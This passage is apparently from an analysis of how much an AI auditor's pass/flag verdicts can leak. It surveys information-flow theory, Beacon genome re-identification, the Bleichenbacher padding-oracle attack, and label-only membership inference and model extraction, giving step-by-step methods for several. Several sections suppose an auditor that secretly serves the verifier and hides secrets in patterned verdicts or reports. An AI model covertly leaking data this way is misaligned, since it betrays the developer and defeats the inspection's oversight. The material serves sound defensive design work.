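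The same limit applies to other payoffs. According to Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, the so-called "Miracle" theorem shows that a channel's maximum min-entropy leakage is an upper limit on its g-leakage, for any prior and any non-negative gain function. The maximum is also an upper limit on Shannon leakage. One two-way verdict can therefore at most double a rival's expected payoff, and a developer can rely on this limit without knowing what the rival wants.

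But the theorem's condition fails when a wrong decision can lose money. The leaked bit raised the invented rival's best payoff from zero to $40 million, which is more than any multiple of zero.

### Putting several answers together

Capacities are easy to combine, because adding up the limits for separate answers always gives a safe limit for the series. Adding up actual leakages can give a total that is too low or too high. Two outputs that each leak nothing on their own may leak something together, and two that each leak one bit may leak only one bit in total.

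The cancer test illustrates the first possibility. One result has a min-entropy leakage of zero because it never changes the best guess. But if a patient takes the test twice and the errors are independent, two positive results raise the probability of cancer to 57%. This changes the best guess, so the two results together leak a little.

In Ngo and Huisman's example of overlap, a program displays the last bit of a secret three-bit number and then displays its last two bits. Separately, these outputs would leak 1 bit and 2 bits, but together they leak only 2, because the second output includes the first. If the program instead displays the first bit and then the last two, an observer who sees both outputs learns the whole number, and an analyst who looks only at the final output will miss one of the three leaked bits.

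*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) calculates limits on the leakage of a combined system from the leakages of its parts. It distinguishes parts that work on different secrets from parts that work on the same one. Weekly verdicts about new training runs are closer to the case of different secrets, while repeated verdicts about one old run share a secret. For parts that share a secret, the paper proves an upper limit on the total g-leakage. The method saves a great deal of calculation because the table for the whole system grows exponentially with the number of parts.

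Their results assume that, once the secret is fixed, the outcome of one part doesn't influence that of another. This is reasonable for two separate machines with independent errors, but it isn't safe for one auditor that answers every query and may be working for the verifier. Such an auditor could give a random verdict one week, then repeat it the next week if the invented developer uses the training method or reverse it if not. Either verdict alone would reveal nothing, but the two together would reveal the secret. The *k* log2(*m*) limit still holds in this case, since it allows the two verdicts to reveal up to 2 bits.

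### What one rare answer can reveal

All these limits apply only to averages, so a rare answer can exceed them. The usual measure of how much a single answer reveals is its *surprise*, log2(1 / P(*y*)). If the verifier expects a flag once in 1,000 verdicts, a flag carries about 10 bits of surprise, while a "pass" carries about 0.0014 bits. The average verdict carries about 0.011 bits.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer is working on one of 1,000 equally likely secret projects, and that the auditor would flag only one of them. A flag raises the verifier's chance of naming the project from 1/1,000 to certainty, while a "pass" raises it only to 1/999. On average, the chance rises to 2/1,000, the doubling that a one-bit limit allows.

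Some researchers instead measure how much a single answer reveals. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) describes a belief-based measure, which compares how far the observer's beliefs were from the truth before and after a single run of a program. When the secret determines the output, this measure equals the output's surprise.

Bayes' rule at least ensures that very revealing answers are rare. An answer with probability *p* can't multiply the probability of any secret by more than 1/*p*, so an answer that makes a secret 1,000 times more probable has a probability of at most 1/1,000. With 104 verdicts a year about unrelated matters, a verifier should expect such an answer at most about once in ten years.

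This should reassure a regulator that inspects many companies more than it reassures any one developer. The average covers all the secrets the verifier thinks possible, but the developer knows which secret it has. If it is working on the one project that triggers a flag, the first verdict will reveal its secret.

Scoring every system by its worst possible output isn't a good solution either. Smith points out that a lucky guess at a password reveals it completely, so by that standard a password checker is as bad as a program that prints the password. Differential privacy instead limits what any output, however rare, can reveal about a single record. It guarantees that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output.

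### Why designers count outputs

Calculating leakage exactly requires a prior, and the verifier and developer may disagree about it. Alvim and colleagues (2014) note that it is often unreasonable to assume, as is usual, that all secrets are equally likely, and cite large studies showing that people don't choose passwords uniformly. Suppose the hypothetical verifier were 99% sure that the largest run was below 10^27 FLOP. The Shannon leakage of a perfect auditor's verdict would then be 0.08 bits instead of 1. A verifier that wanted permission for more queries would have a reason to claim such confidence, and the developer could not easily check the claim.

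Outside knowledge makes the problem worse, because it can connect an output to a secret that seems unrelated. Alvim and colleagues repeat an example from Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy. Someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Similarly, a competitor might learn something about a developer's finances or next release from a verdict about training runs. No one can list every such connection in advance, but Alvim and colleagues prove that the capacity of the original output also limits what it can reveal through any of them.

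Even with an agreed prior, leakage may be too hard to calculate. An analyst can show that a program breaks noninterference by finding two secrets that produce different outputs, but measuring leakage requires finding out how many secrets lead to each output. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that just checking whether leakage stays below a given limit is *PP-hard*, even for programs that have no loops and use only true/false variables. Computer scientists believe PP-hard problems are harder than checking noninterference for such programs. In an earlier paper, *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), Yasuoka and Terauchi found that deciding which of two such programs leaks more is also as hard as a large class of counting problems.

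These proofs concern the hardest cases, and many simple programs are easy to analyse. Ah-Fat and Huth found a quick formula for calculations that only multiply secret numbers by constants and add the results. An AI auditor reading large files is much harder to analyse. One megabyte of records can take 2^8,000,000 different forms, and a full channel table would need a row for each. Nobody knows how to derive the entries from a large model's weights.

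Analysts can instead estimate leakage by running a system many times on varied inputs. Kawamoto and colleagues warn that this takes a great deal of computation when there are many possible secrets and outputs. The method may still reveal accidental leaks, such as a tendency to flag unusually long files. It is a poor defence against an auditor with a hidden trigger, because the test inputs may never contain the trigger.

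Designers therefore fall back on capacity, which they can calculate by counting outputs, without a prior, a list of the rival's aims or any understanding of the model. But capacity may be far higher than what an honest auditor leaks. If the invented developer's records never changed, a year of truthful verdicts about its largest run would leak 1 bit, while the capacity of those 52 verdicts is 52 bits.

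## How repeated yes/no answers add up

A verifier that can choose each question after seeing the last answer can find a hidden number quickly. Suppose the invented developer has filed no notices, its largest training run lies in band 11 of the 16, and the verifier may set a new compute threshold every week. The verifier first asks about runs above band 8, and the auditor truthfully answers "flag", which leaves bands 9 to 16. The verifier then asks about runs above band 12, and a "pass" leaves bands 9 to 12. A "flag" for runs above band 10 leaves bands 11 and 12, and a "pass" for runs above band 11 leaves only band 11. This method, called *binary search*, extracts the 4-bit secret in four weeks, and six more weeks would narrow the size of the run to within 1%.

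Questions that depend on earlier answers are *adaptive queries*. If the verifier had to name its thresholds in advance, four thresholds would divide the 16 bands into only five groups, and it would need 15 to be sure of finding the exact band.

Repeating the agreed query on unchanged records can only correct an unreliable auditor's errors. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1% of the time. The verifier still learns only whether the run is above or below 10^27 FLOP.

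Real records change, so a series of answers can also reveal when something changed. If "pass" turns to "flag" in week 30, the verifier learns that an unreported run crossed the threshold at about that time. If the flag then stays in place, a year of weekly verdicts has 53 possible patterns, because the flag can first appear in any of the 52 weeks or not at all. The series can reveal up to log2(53), or about 5.7 bits. The verifier is entitled to know about the violation, but a rival that sees the verdicts could compare the date with the developer's chip deliveries and product releases.

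### A yes/no service for genomes

Since the mid-2010s, geneticists have run a yes/no service called a *Beacon* over private records, and researchers have attacked it repeatedly. A Beacon answers questions such as whether any genome in a collection has the letter C at position 32,936,732 of chromosome 13. Researchers use Beacons to find collections worth applying to see in full. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (Fiume, Cupak and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019, 40 organisations had set up more than 100 Beacons, and the network linking them had received over 1.5 million queries.

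The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which created the project, knew that the answers leaked some information but judged the risk acceptable. Each Beacon pooled many people's genomes and answered only yes or no, and anyone looking for a particular person would already need much of that person's genome. But a person's presence in a collection can be a secret. Some Beacons cover only people with a certain condition, such as autism, so anyone who finds a person there also learns the diagnosis.

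*Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed how to find out whether someone is in a Beacon's collection. The attacker lists genetic variants that the target carries and asks the Beacon about each one. If the target is in the collection, every answer should be "yes". If not, an answer is "yes" only when someone in the collection carries the same variant. The attacker then uses a *likelihood-ratio test* to compare how probable the answers are in each case.

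For a variant with frequency *f* in the population and a Beacon with *N* people,

P("yes" if the target is absent) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^(2*N*).

The exponent is 2*N* because each person has two copies of almost every stretch of DNA. In a Beacon of 1,000 people, somebody is almost certain to carry a variant found in one copy in 100, so a "yes" about it gives the attacker almost no information. For a variant found in one copy in 10,000, the probability of a "yes" is only about 18% if the target is not in the Beacon. The probability of three such answers in a row is about 0.6%, if people inherit the three variants independently. The test allows for some mismatches because sequencing machines make mistakes; with perfect data, a single "no" about a variant the target carries would prove that the target is absent.

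Shringarpure and Bustamante assumed that the attacker knew the overall distribution of variant frequencies but not how common each variant was. Under that assumption, the attacker only counts the "yes" answers. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (Al Aziz, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2017) reports that this version needed 5,000 queries to identify someone in a simulated Beacon of 1,000 people, and only 250 variants for a Beacon built from 65 real Europeans. The attack could also detect the target's relatives.

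*Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, by Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, used public data on how common most variants are to ask about the target's rarest variants first. Against a Beacon of about 250 Europeans, three queries were enough to identify every member tested, with a false alarm for 5% of non-members. An attacker who wrongly used East Asian variant frequencies still needed only 36 queries. The earlier figure of 5,000 queries is not directly comparable, because the Beacons differed in size. But each answer was still only yes or no, and most of the improvement came from choosing better questions.

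### What the defences cost

Rare variants give the attacker most of the evidence, so the obvious defence is to hide them. Raisaro and colleagues built a Beacon from 1,235 people that answered "yes" only if at least two of them carried the variant. This stopped the attack almost entirely, but it hid 40% of the variants in the collection, including those most likely to interest researchers. In the logs of a similar service, 85% of queries were for variants with a frequency below one in 1,000.

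A milder version gives a false "no" for a random 15% of the variants that only one person carries. It held the attacker's success rate to 35% or less and made about 6% of the Beacon's answers false.

The third defence that Raisaro and colleagues tested gives each person in the collection a separate budget for each user. The budget starts at −log(*p*), where *p* sets the strongest evidence the Beacon will permit. At *p* = 0.05, an attacker can't collect a run of "yes" answers that would occur less than 5% of the time if the target weren't in the collection. Each "yes" reduces the budget of everyone who carries the variant by −log(1 − (1 − *f*)^(2*N*)). Once a person's budget is too small for a query, the Beacon answers as if that person weren't there.

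With natural logarithms and *p* = 0.05, the allowance is 3.0. In a Beacon of 1,000 people, a "yes" about a variant found in one copy in 10,000 uses 1.7 of each carrier's allowance. A second such query would exceed the allowance, so the Beacon would leave those carriers out of its answer. A "yes" about a variant found in one copy in 100 uses almost none. The allowance therefore limits what a user can learn about any one person but still lets the user ask many harmless questions. Raisaro and colleagues estimated that a typical researcher could ask 2,000 questions before the answers got worse. They assumed that each user had a single account and did not share answers with others.

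Operators that don't track their users must rely on hiding or falsifying answers. *A community effort to protect genomic data sharing, collaboration and outsourcing* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 competition, the iDASH challenge, to find the best way to do this. Entrants had to protect a Beacon of 500 genomes so that the test detected no more than 60% of its members, while answering as many queries correctly as possible. The winners, from Vanderbilt University, treated the choice of false answers as an optimisation problem. Their Beacon answered 160,000 queries without giving the attacker any power to detect members, but 11.5% of the answers were wrong.

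Operators can also merge several Beacons into one, as Fiume and colleagues suggest. This increases *N*, so a "yes" is more likely to come from someone other than the target, and obscures which collection the person belongs to. But it makes the service less useful to a researcher who wants to know where to apply.

### Reconstructing genomes

*Genome Reconstruction Attacks Against Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Ayoz, Ayday and Cicek, 2021) showed that an attacker can succeed without already having the target's genome. The Global Alliance had taken some comfort from thinking the genome was required. The attacker instead records a Beacon's answers before and after new people join. Any answer that switches from "no" to "yes" must be due to a newcomer. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so the attacker can sort the new variants into separate genomes, then use visible traits such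 as eye colour to decide which genome belongs to the target.

When three people joined a Beacon of 50, up to 90% of the variants the attack assigned to the target were correct, and the attack found up to 90% of the variants the target had. When ten people joined at once, these figures fell to 70% and 80%. The attacker must know roughly when the target joined and have saved the earlier answers.

*Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (Saleem, Cicek and Sav, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither requirement. The attacker queries the Beacon once about each variant of interest and looks up how common the variants are and which tend to occur together. An optimisation program then assigns the variants to imaginary members until the collection fits these statistics. For 50 people and 1,000 randomly chosen variants, the reconstructed genomes scored 70% on a measure that combines the two kinds of accuracy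 above. A simple method that ignored which variants tend to occur together scored 45%. The risk was substantially higher for Beacons that also release the frequency of each variant.

The attacker's table has 50,000 entries, one for each combination of person and variant, yet 1,000 yes/no answers carry at most 1,000 bits. Even if each answer included a frequency, the total would be below 7,000 bits. Much of the remaining information comes from public knowledge about human genetics. A limit on leakage restricts only what the answers add, so a rival that already knows a lot about how AI companies train models may be able to reconstruct much more than the leaked bits alone describe.

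Refusing to answer also protects less when variants are linked. Saleem and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker used such links to infer answers to questions it had never asked.

### The Portuguese Beacon

A Beacon in Portugal now uses the budget defence on real data. Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, say it is the first Beacon with an algorithm to prevent re-identification. Users must log in, and the budget applies to collections they don't have permission to see in full. The system stores every answer it gives under the budget, so users who repeat a question get the stored answer without using up more of their budget. If the collection grows, the operators can recalculate everyone's budget from the stored history.

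In a trial with *p* = 0.1, simulated attackers could ask an average of 20 questions about a target before the Beacon began to leave that person out. Individual attacks lasted between one and 52 questions. Honest researchers, simulated with the stricter setting that the Beacon actually uses, fared worse in small collections:

| People in the collection | Average number of queries before the budget first altered an answer | Researchers whose first answer was already altered |
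|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

These numbers are far below the 2,000 queries that Raisaro and colleagues reported, partly because of the stricter setting. The Portuguese simulations also queried randomly chosen variants and stopped as soon as a single person dropped out of an answer.

The budget's main weakness is collusion. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that even with *p* as high as 0.5, five users who know its value can together identify someone. Each user can collect evidence that would occur by chance half the time. All five sets would occur together by chance about one time in 32, which is below the usual 5% cut-off. The users stop just before their allowances run out, so they never receive a false "no". The operators therefore keep *p* secret. Colluders who don't know it can't tell whether a "no" means the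 target is absent or the allowance has run out, and each "no" weakens their evidence.

### Decrypting a message with yes/no answers

Yes/no answers can also expose a secret of a thousand bits. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker could decrypt a message by repeatedly asking a server whether altered versions of it were well formed. The attack targeted RSA, an encryption method that websites used to set up secure connections. RSA treats a message as a large number *m*, raises it to a public power *e*, and keeps the remainder after division by a public number *n*. The formatting standard required each message to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and some servers returned an error if a decrypted message did not.

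The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker records an encrypted message, *c*, that someone else has sent to the server.
2. The attacker picks a number *s*, multiplies *c* by *s*^*e*, and sends the result to the server. RSA's mathematics ensures that it decrypts to *m* × *s* (again keeping only the remainder after division by *n*).
3. The server usually finds nonsense and returns an error. Occasionally the decrypted number happens to have the right format, and the server carries on.
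4. A success means that the number began with the two fixed bytes, which typically puts it in a range covering about 1/65,536 of the possible values. The attacker knows *s*, so it can work backwards to a set of narrow ranges, one of which must contain *m*.
5. The attacker tries more values of *s* and keeps only the ranges that fit every success. When one range is left, it chooses each new *s* so that a success cuts the range roughly in half, and continues until a single number remains.

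Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key. By his formula, nearly all of them are needed to find the first three successes. The roughly 1,000 halvings that follow need only about 11,000 queries, because by then the attacker knows enough about *m* to choose numbers with a good chance of success. For some key lengths, the total would have been only about 8,000 queries. Hiding the error message does not necessarily help, because a server that checks a signature after checking the format may take measurably longer to reject a well-formed message.

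The server, the Beacon and the invented auditor all give one-bit answers, but how much they reveal depends mainly on who chooses the inputs. If the records don't change, a year of answers about the agreed threshold can reveal only one bit about the invented developer's largest run. Allowing four different verdicts on the same question would raise the maximum to two bits. Keeping yes/no answers but letting the verifier choose a new threshold each week would raise it to 52 bits. The verifier can't learn more than the outputs' total capacity, however it chooses its questions, but a free choice can get it close to that limit. An auditor that secretly works for the verifier can use the full capacity to leak secrets, whatever the questions are.

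### From Beacons to AI inspections

The hypothetical inspection allows far fewer queries than these services. At 104 verdicts a year, a million queries would take about 10,000 years, and the original attack on a Beacon of 1,000 people would take 48 years. But three well-chosen queries would take only two weeks.

An AI auditor can also answer broader questions than a Beacon can. Each Beacon query concerns one position in the genome, so an attacker has to infer a person's presence from several answers. A verifier could ask an AI auditor whether any of the developer's training code uses a certain method. One truthful answer would reveal the bit that was worth $40 million to the hypothetical rival, even if the agreement allowed only one query.

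Broad questions can also reveal specific facts when they overlap. Suppose the auditor reports that the developer has an unreported run in one of its two data centres, then answers "pass" when asked about the first data centre alone. The verifier can infer that the run took place in the second. Neither question was about the second data centre alone, so a developer that reviewed them separately could miss the problem.

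Leakage through changes applies almost directly to inspections, because weekly verdicts supply the before-and-after answers that Ayoz and colleagues' attacker had to collect. Their attack was less accurate when more people joined at once. Similarly, a monthly verdict reveals when an event happened less precisely than a weekly one, but the verifier may have to wait longer to learn of a violation.

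Some of the Beacon defences would suit an inspection. The sealed environment could return a stored verdict whenever the question and the records are unchanged, so that repeating a question would not average out a fallible auditor's errors. The developer could also set a separate budget for each secret, as the Portuguese Beacon does for each person, instead of only counting queries. But separate budgets for each recipient would offer little protection if a state shared verdicts with its companies or several verifiers pooled their answers.

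Hiding rare facts or falsifying answers would be much harder to accept in an inspection. A Beacon can ignore a variant that only one person carries and still be useful, but an auditor that ignored anything it found only once would miss a developer that broke the rule once. At the error rate of the winning iDASH challenge entry, about 12 of the hypothetical inspection's 104 yearly verdicts would be wrong, and the verifier wouldn't know which.

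## Attacks that need only a model's final label

Just as a Beacon's answers can reveal who is in a collection of genomes, an AI model's answers can reveal what was in its training data, and sometimes the model's own weights. Researchers have studied this mostly in *classifiers*, models that sort images or other items into a fixed list of classes. A classifier calculates a *confidence score* for each class, such as 0.97 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", and outputs the class with the highest score as its *label*. An auditor that answers "pass" or "flag" is in effect a classifier with two labels.

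In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Membership in its training data reveals a person's diagnosis, as membership in some Beacons does. In *model extraction*, an attacker tries to rebuild a model from its answers, either by recovering the weights or by making a copy that behaves the same way.

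Early membership attacks relied on confidence scores. Most models *overfit*, meaning they perform better on their training data than on new data, and they tend to be more confident about items they trained on. An attacker could submit an item and guess that it was in the training data if the score was high. The obvious defence was to hide or blur the scores and leave the labels unchanged, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues call *confidence masking*. An inspection that releases only "pass" or "flag" hides the auditor's confidence in the same way.

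### How a label can stand in for a confidence score

The simplest label-only attack guesses that an item is a member whenever the model labels it correctly. On an even mix of members and non-members,

accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (accuracy on training items − accuracy on new items) / 2.

If a model labels all its training items correctly but only 80% of new ones, this attack is right 60% of the time.

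A better attack measures how much an item has to change before its label does. Inputs where the label changes form the model's *decision boundary*, and items that the model is confident about usually lie further from it. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the connection is exact. The model multiplies an input *x* by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a confidence score. The distance from *x* to the boundary is

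|*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. It is the same for every input, so anyone who can measure distances can rank items by confidence without seeing a single score. Deep networks follow this rule only approximately, but that is enough for the attack, which works as follows:

1. The attacker submits the item. If the label is wrong, the attacker guesses that the item is not a member.
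2. Otherwise, the attacker takes another input that has a different label and moves it towards the item until it reaches the boundary.
3. The attacker moves along the boundary, using the label after each small step to stay on it, and looks for the point closest to the item.
4. If the remaining distance is above a threshold, the attacker guesses that the item is a member.

The attacker can choose the threshold by practising on a *shadow model*, a similar model that it trained itself and whose members it knows. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) sets the threshold without a shadow model, using the distances measured for images of random noise, which could not have been in the training data. For one model in the paper, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

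### How well the attacks worked

Choquette-Choo and colleagues used about 2,500 queries per image to match the best score-based attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their attack correctly guessed whether an image was in the training data 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the score-based attack. But just checking whether the model labelled the image correctly gave the right answer 83.5% of the time, so the model must have been 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Few developers would release a model that overfitted so badly. On handwritten digits, where the model overfitted much less, the attack was right only 57.8% of the time.

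The same researchers also attacked four non-image datasets. They added random changes to each item and counted how often the label stayed the same, using 10,000 queries per item. On the Location dataset, the attack was right 89.2% of the time, against 92.6% for the score-based attack. They then added MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores but never the label. The score-based attack fell to 50%, the same as random guessing, while the label-only attack stayed at 89.2% because the labels it received had not changed.

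Li and Zhang found the same with MemGuard. They measured success by *AUC*, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. MemGuard cut the AUC of a score-based attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.87 to 0.52 but left their boundary attack at 0.87.

Limiting the number of queries did not stop the boundary attack. On the models that Li and Zhang used to test query limits, the attack still had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 with only 131 queries per item.

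In Li and Zhang's other attack, the attacker submits its own images to the model, trains a copy on the returned labels, and runs a score-based attack on the copy. This reached an AUC of 0.94 against one CIFAR-10 model without ever asking that model about the item itself. A developer could therefore forbid every question about a sensitive item and still fail to protect it, if an attacker is allowed to ask enough questions about similar items.

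### An attack with one query

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of queries to the target model to one. The attacker first trains several other models on data similar to the target's, leaving out the item being tested. The attacker then alters the item little by little until these models mislabel it. The change should now be just large enough to make a model that never trained on the original mislabel the altered item. The attacker submits the altered item to the target, and if the target still gives the right label, the original was probably in its training data.

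On an even mix of members and non-members from CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the items that this one-query attack identified as members were members. The best earlier label-only attack that Peng and colleagues tested reached 71.4%, using about 6,000 queries per item. However, the one-query attack found only 5% of the members at this setting.

Here too, the average understates a serious leak. The attack identifies about one item in 38 as a member. For the rest, the attacker can do little better than guess, so the overall chance of being right rises only from 50% to 52.4%, a min-entropy leakage of 0.07 bits. But a person whose record is identified has lost their privacy almost completely. Peng and colleagues therefore reject accuracy and AUC as measures of the threat, and instead ask how many members an attack can find while wrongly identifying very few non-members.

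Their own test is also limited, because half of its items were members. At the setting above, the attack wrongly flags about one non-member in 500 as a member. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about 97% of the items it flagged would be non-members. A single label is therefore much more useful to an attacker who already suspects a particular item than to one searching through thousands.

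### Which defences worked

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that defences failed if they only altered the model's scores. Two defences that changed how the model learned worked consistently: strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training, which adds noise as the model learns. Both made the model less accurate. When the researchers weakened the private training enough to keep the original accuracy, its formal privacy guarantee became almost meaningless. The best compromise was to start with a model already trained on other data, then train it privately on the sensitive data.

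Reducing overfitting does not always prevent these attacks. Developers often train image models on shifted copies of each picture, which usually improves their accuracy on new ones. In one experiment, this raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%, but it also made an attack that submitted shifted copies more successful, because the model had learned those copies too. Unusual items were also easier to identify than typical ones, much as rare variants are in a Beacon.

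Li and Zhang and Peng and colleagues likewise found that only strong measures during training made much difference, and that these reduced accuracy.

### Language models and doubts about the tests

A large language model usually sees each training text only a few times, so it has less opportunity to overfit than a small image classifier. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the stability attack on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They swapped or replaced words in a text and checked how much the model's continuation changed. The attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

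The PETAL attack uses the model's predicted text. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, records the next *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces, and compares this with the real one. The attacker then repeats this with slightly longer beginnings until the text ends. A predicted token that is close in meaning to the real one suggests that the model gave the real one a high probability. The attacker uses another, openly available model to work out how closeness in meaning translates into probability. Texts that seem very probable are more likely to be members of the training data.

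PETAL reached an AUC of 0.64 against Pythia, while attacks that could see the model's probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.66. However, each label PETAL uses can carry much more information than a verdict, roughly 15 bits, because it is a token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The attacker also collects one label for every token in the text.

What this result measures is also debatable, because an attack could do well on the benchmark, WikiMIA, just by telling old news from new. Its members are Wikipedia texts about older events, and its non-members are texts about events after the model's release. He and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but think the distinction is still useful in practice. They also used MIMIR, which is designed to make members and non-members as similar as possible. There, the AUC against the same model was 0.54 on general web text and 0.87 on code. Even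 the crude method of swapping words reached 0.78 on code. The higher scores on code matter to an AI company because its code may contain its most valuable secrets.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) looks beyond individual texts. It studies whether someone who sees only a model's written output can tell if the training data included material about a particular entity, such as one of the developer's customers.

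### Rebuilding a network from its labels

Li and Zhang credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first attack on a model's parameters, in 2016. But *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to 1991, when Baum showed how to learn networks of up to four neurons from their labels.

Recent attacks target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. The attack recovers the weights in five steps:

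1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and uses binary search to find a point between them on the decision boundary.
2. It follows the boundary, which is flat until a neuron switches on or off. There the boundary usually bends, and that neuron's total is exactly zero.
3. Each bend gives the attacker an equation. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has two inputs and switches at (2, 0) and (0, 4). Then 2*w*₁ + *b* = 0 and 4*w*₂ + *b* = 0, so *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −4.
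4. The attacker works out on which side of the bend the neuron is active, because the values 2, 1, −4 and −2, −1, 4 both fit the equations. It can ignore the overall scale, since the next layer's weights can make up for it.
5. Once it has the first layer, the attacker can calculate what the second layer receives, and it repeats the process layer by layer.

The fourth step was the hardest. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first method that could in theory copy a ReLU network's behaviour from labels alone. But according to Carlini and colleagues, it had to guess the signs, which took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. They found a much faster method and reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier.

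Later work makes that result look less complete. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out that some neurons are active for almost every input. An attacker may need exponentially many queries to see such a neuron switch off, and the attack can't continue without its weights. They showed how to recover the missing information from the next layer. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), they noted that Carlini and colleagues had tested their sign step on trained networks by looking inside them, which a real attacker could not do.

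Their 2026 attack used only labels from start to finish. It copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random-noise inputs. This figure doesn't show how well the copies would agree with the originals on real images. The researchers believe this is the first complete attack of its kind on trained deep networks. A month earlier, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) had reported label-only experiments on a fully connected network and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

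Networks of this size have about 14,000 parameters, while the invented developer's best model has 10^12. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input. For each six-layer network, the attack used 400,000 points where the boundary bends. Even if each point took only one query, collecting them at 104 verdicts a year would take more than 3,800 years.

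### How far the comparison with inspections goes

The table compares these attacks with the invented inspection.

| | Label-only attacks | Invented inspection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The attacker | Both sides agree the query, and the developer supplies the records | The verifier can't look for a boundary unless it may vary the question |
| Number of queries | From one to about 15,000 per item for membership; at least hundreds of thousands to copy a small network | 104 a year | Extraction is out of reach, but a one-query attack is not |
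| Where the secret is | In the model that answers | In the files that the auditor reads | The auditor can look up a fact that an attacker would have to infer |
| Whether answers are repeatable | The same input gives the same label | Records change, and the auditor may answer the same question differently | Searching for a boundary is harder, but repeating a question may reveal the auditor's confidence |

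The biggest difference is where the secret is. The verifier would gain nothing by copying the auditor, since both sides agreed on that model, unless the auditor has memorised secrets in its own weights. The verifier also wouldn't need a membership attack if it could ask the auditor whether a certain customer's conversations are in the training data. No defence built into the developer's model would change the auditor's answer.

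The attacks apply more directly when the verifier tests the developer's model rather than the developer's records. For example, an inspection might run the verifier's questions about biological weapons on the model inside the sealed environment and release a pass or fail for each. The verifier would then be choosing a secret model's inputs and receiving its labels. Thousands of these results would give the verifier the kind of access the attacks need. Releasing only one result for the whole set of questions would not.

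Hiding the auditor's confidence doesn't protect an inspection, just as it doesn't protect a classifier. Suppose an auditor that chooses its words partly at random would flag a piece of code 70% of the time. A verifier that could ask about the code 100 times would learn this figure to within about nine percentage points, even though each answer was only "pass" or "flag". Returning a stored verdict when a question is repeated prevents this, but the verifier can still ask slightly different questions.

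Slightly different questions reveal the most when the true value is close to the threshold between two verdicts. Suppose the invented developer has filed no notice, and the verifier asks twice whether any run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, first excluding the computation lost to crashes and then including it. Both sides know that crashes added 5%. If the largest run is far below the limit, both answers are "pass" and the verifier learns little more than it would from one. But if the first answer is "pass" and the second is "flag", the run without crashes must be between 0.95 and 1 times 10^27 FLOP. The verifier has then learned the run's size to within about 5% from two one-bit answers, which is more precise than the 4-bit secret it was supposed to be guessing.

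## Choosing between fixed verdicts and written reports

An auditor that explains its findings is more useful than one that answers only "pass" or "flag", but it can leak far more. The table compares output formats by how much information each can carry.

| Output | Possible outputs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" or "flag" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "True", "false", "unsure" or "error" | 4 | 2 bits |
| The number of one record among 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
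| A report of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000^200 | About 3,120 bits |

A 200-token report is only about 150 words long, but it can carry as much information as 30 years of verdicts can in the invented inspection. That is more than enough to hold both the developer's 1,000-bit training recipe and its 256-bit encryption key.

### How much a readable report can carry

A report could carry 3,120 bits only if the auditor may output any sequence of tokens, and nearly all such sequences are gibberish. In a readable report, each word limits what can come next. If 16 tokens would be equally natural at each point, each token carries 4 bits and the whole report carries 800. That is still more than the 580 bits that a year of the invented verdicts could leak.

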